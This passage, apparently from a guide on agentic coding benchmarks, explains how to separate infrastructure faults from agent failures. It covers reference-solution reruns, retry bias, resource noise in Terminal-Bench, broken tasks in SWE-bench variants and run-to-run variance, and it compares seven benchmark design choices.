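1. Before testing any agents, run the reference solution several times and repair or remove tasks where it fails. Bogin and colleagues ran their expert solutions three times in a row.
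2. Submit an empty answer and make sure that it fails. The *ARE-bench* team also submits a fake answer that looks complete, which should score well below a real attempt.
3. After an agent fails, reset the machine and run the reference solution there again. This has to happen before anyone updates the driver or returns a rented machine.
4. Run the agent's submission again on a machine where the reference solution has just passed.

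The last two results suggest where the fault lies:

| Reference solution on the agent's machine | Agent's submission on a working machine | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | The machine |
| Fails | Fails | Unclear, so the agent needs a new attempt on a working machine |
| Passes | Passes | A temporary fault, or a result that varies between runs |
| Passes | Fails | The agent |

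If the reference solution fails on every machine, the task itself is probably broken. For speed tests, the designer should also compare the reference solution's time with its earlier times. If it used to take 100 milliseconds and now takes 120, whatever slowed it may also have slowed the agent's code.

A few successful reference runs can't rule out an occasional fault. If a fault affects one run in ten, three runs will miss it 73 percent of the time. A 95 percent chance of catching it requires 29 runs, which is practical for a two-minute test but not for an eight-hour training run.

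Designers also need a rule for which attempts to repeat. If an agent passes half the time and gets a second chance after every failure, its score will rise to 75 percent even if the machines work perfectly. Designers should therefore repeat an attempt only when there is separate evidence of a fault, such as a failed reference run.

Running a reference solution can't reveal a change in the agent's own software. Nadgir and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 with two versions of Codex CLI and found that its accuracy was about 40 percent higher with the older one. With the newer version, the model ran fewer commands and wrote much less. Benchmarks should record the version of the agent program as well as the model.

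### Infrastructure noise

Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six resource settings to measure how much computing resources alone can affect a score. The scores with the most and least resources differed by 6 percentage points, which is larger than the gap between many neighboring agents on a leaderboard.

When containers could use up to three times the resources listed for each task, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8 to 2.1 percent, while the agents' scores rose by no more than chance could explain. Even more resources helped agents solve tasks they couldn't solve before, according to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), a summary of the study. Extra resources therefore make the test more reliable, but beyond a certain point they also make it easier.

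Terminal-Bench 4.0's maintainers reset the time, CPU and memory limits by first running the tasks with plenty of spare resources, then choosing limits that didn't affect the final scores. The new version had fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. The same method would work for the CPU side of a GPU benchmark, but a designer can't give a 24-gigabyte card more memory without replacing it.

Correcting faulty tasks can change scores even more. Terminal-Bench (2026) revised 28 tasks for version 2.1 in May. Pass rates rose most on tasks that agents had failed because of outdated dependencies and other drift, unsuitable resource limits or unclear instructions. Snorkel AI, a data company that helped with the revision, compared 14 combinations of model and agent software on the old and new versions. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained the most, at 12.1 percentage points.

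Some benchmarks have much larger problems with their tasks, which more reliable machines wouldn't fix. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, are broken.

Leaving out tasks that won't run also affects the score. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure trouble. An agent that solved 334 of those 477 would score 70.0 percent. On all 500, its score could be from 66.8 to 71.4 percent, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved.

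Even with working machines and sound tasks, agents vary from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified problems. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run.

### The seven choices compared

| Choice | Examples | What it holds fixed | What it stops measuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep tasks on CPUs | *SUPER*, GSO | Removes the GPU, driver and CUDA version | GPU setup, kernels and memory limits |
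| Prepare the environment | *ResearchGym*, SWE-GPU-Bench | The installed software and starting code | Getting a raw repository to work |
| Substitute compatible versions | *ARE-bench* | A working set of packages | Problems that depended on the original versions |
| Shrink the experiment | DeployBench, *SUPER* | A short, affordable run | Full memory use, later crashes and the published result |
| Grade code without running it | PaperBench Code-Dev | Removes hardware from grading | Whether the code runs and gives the right results |
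| Use one hosted machine | GPU MODE, FlashInfer-Bench | The GPU, software and timing method | Speed and correctness on other machines |
| Release recorded measurements | HPCAgent-Bench, CORE-Bench v1.1 | The data behind the published analysis | New agents and errors in the original measurements |
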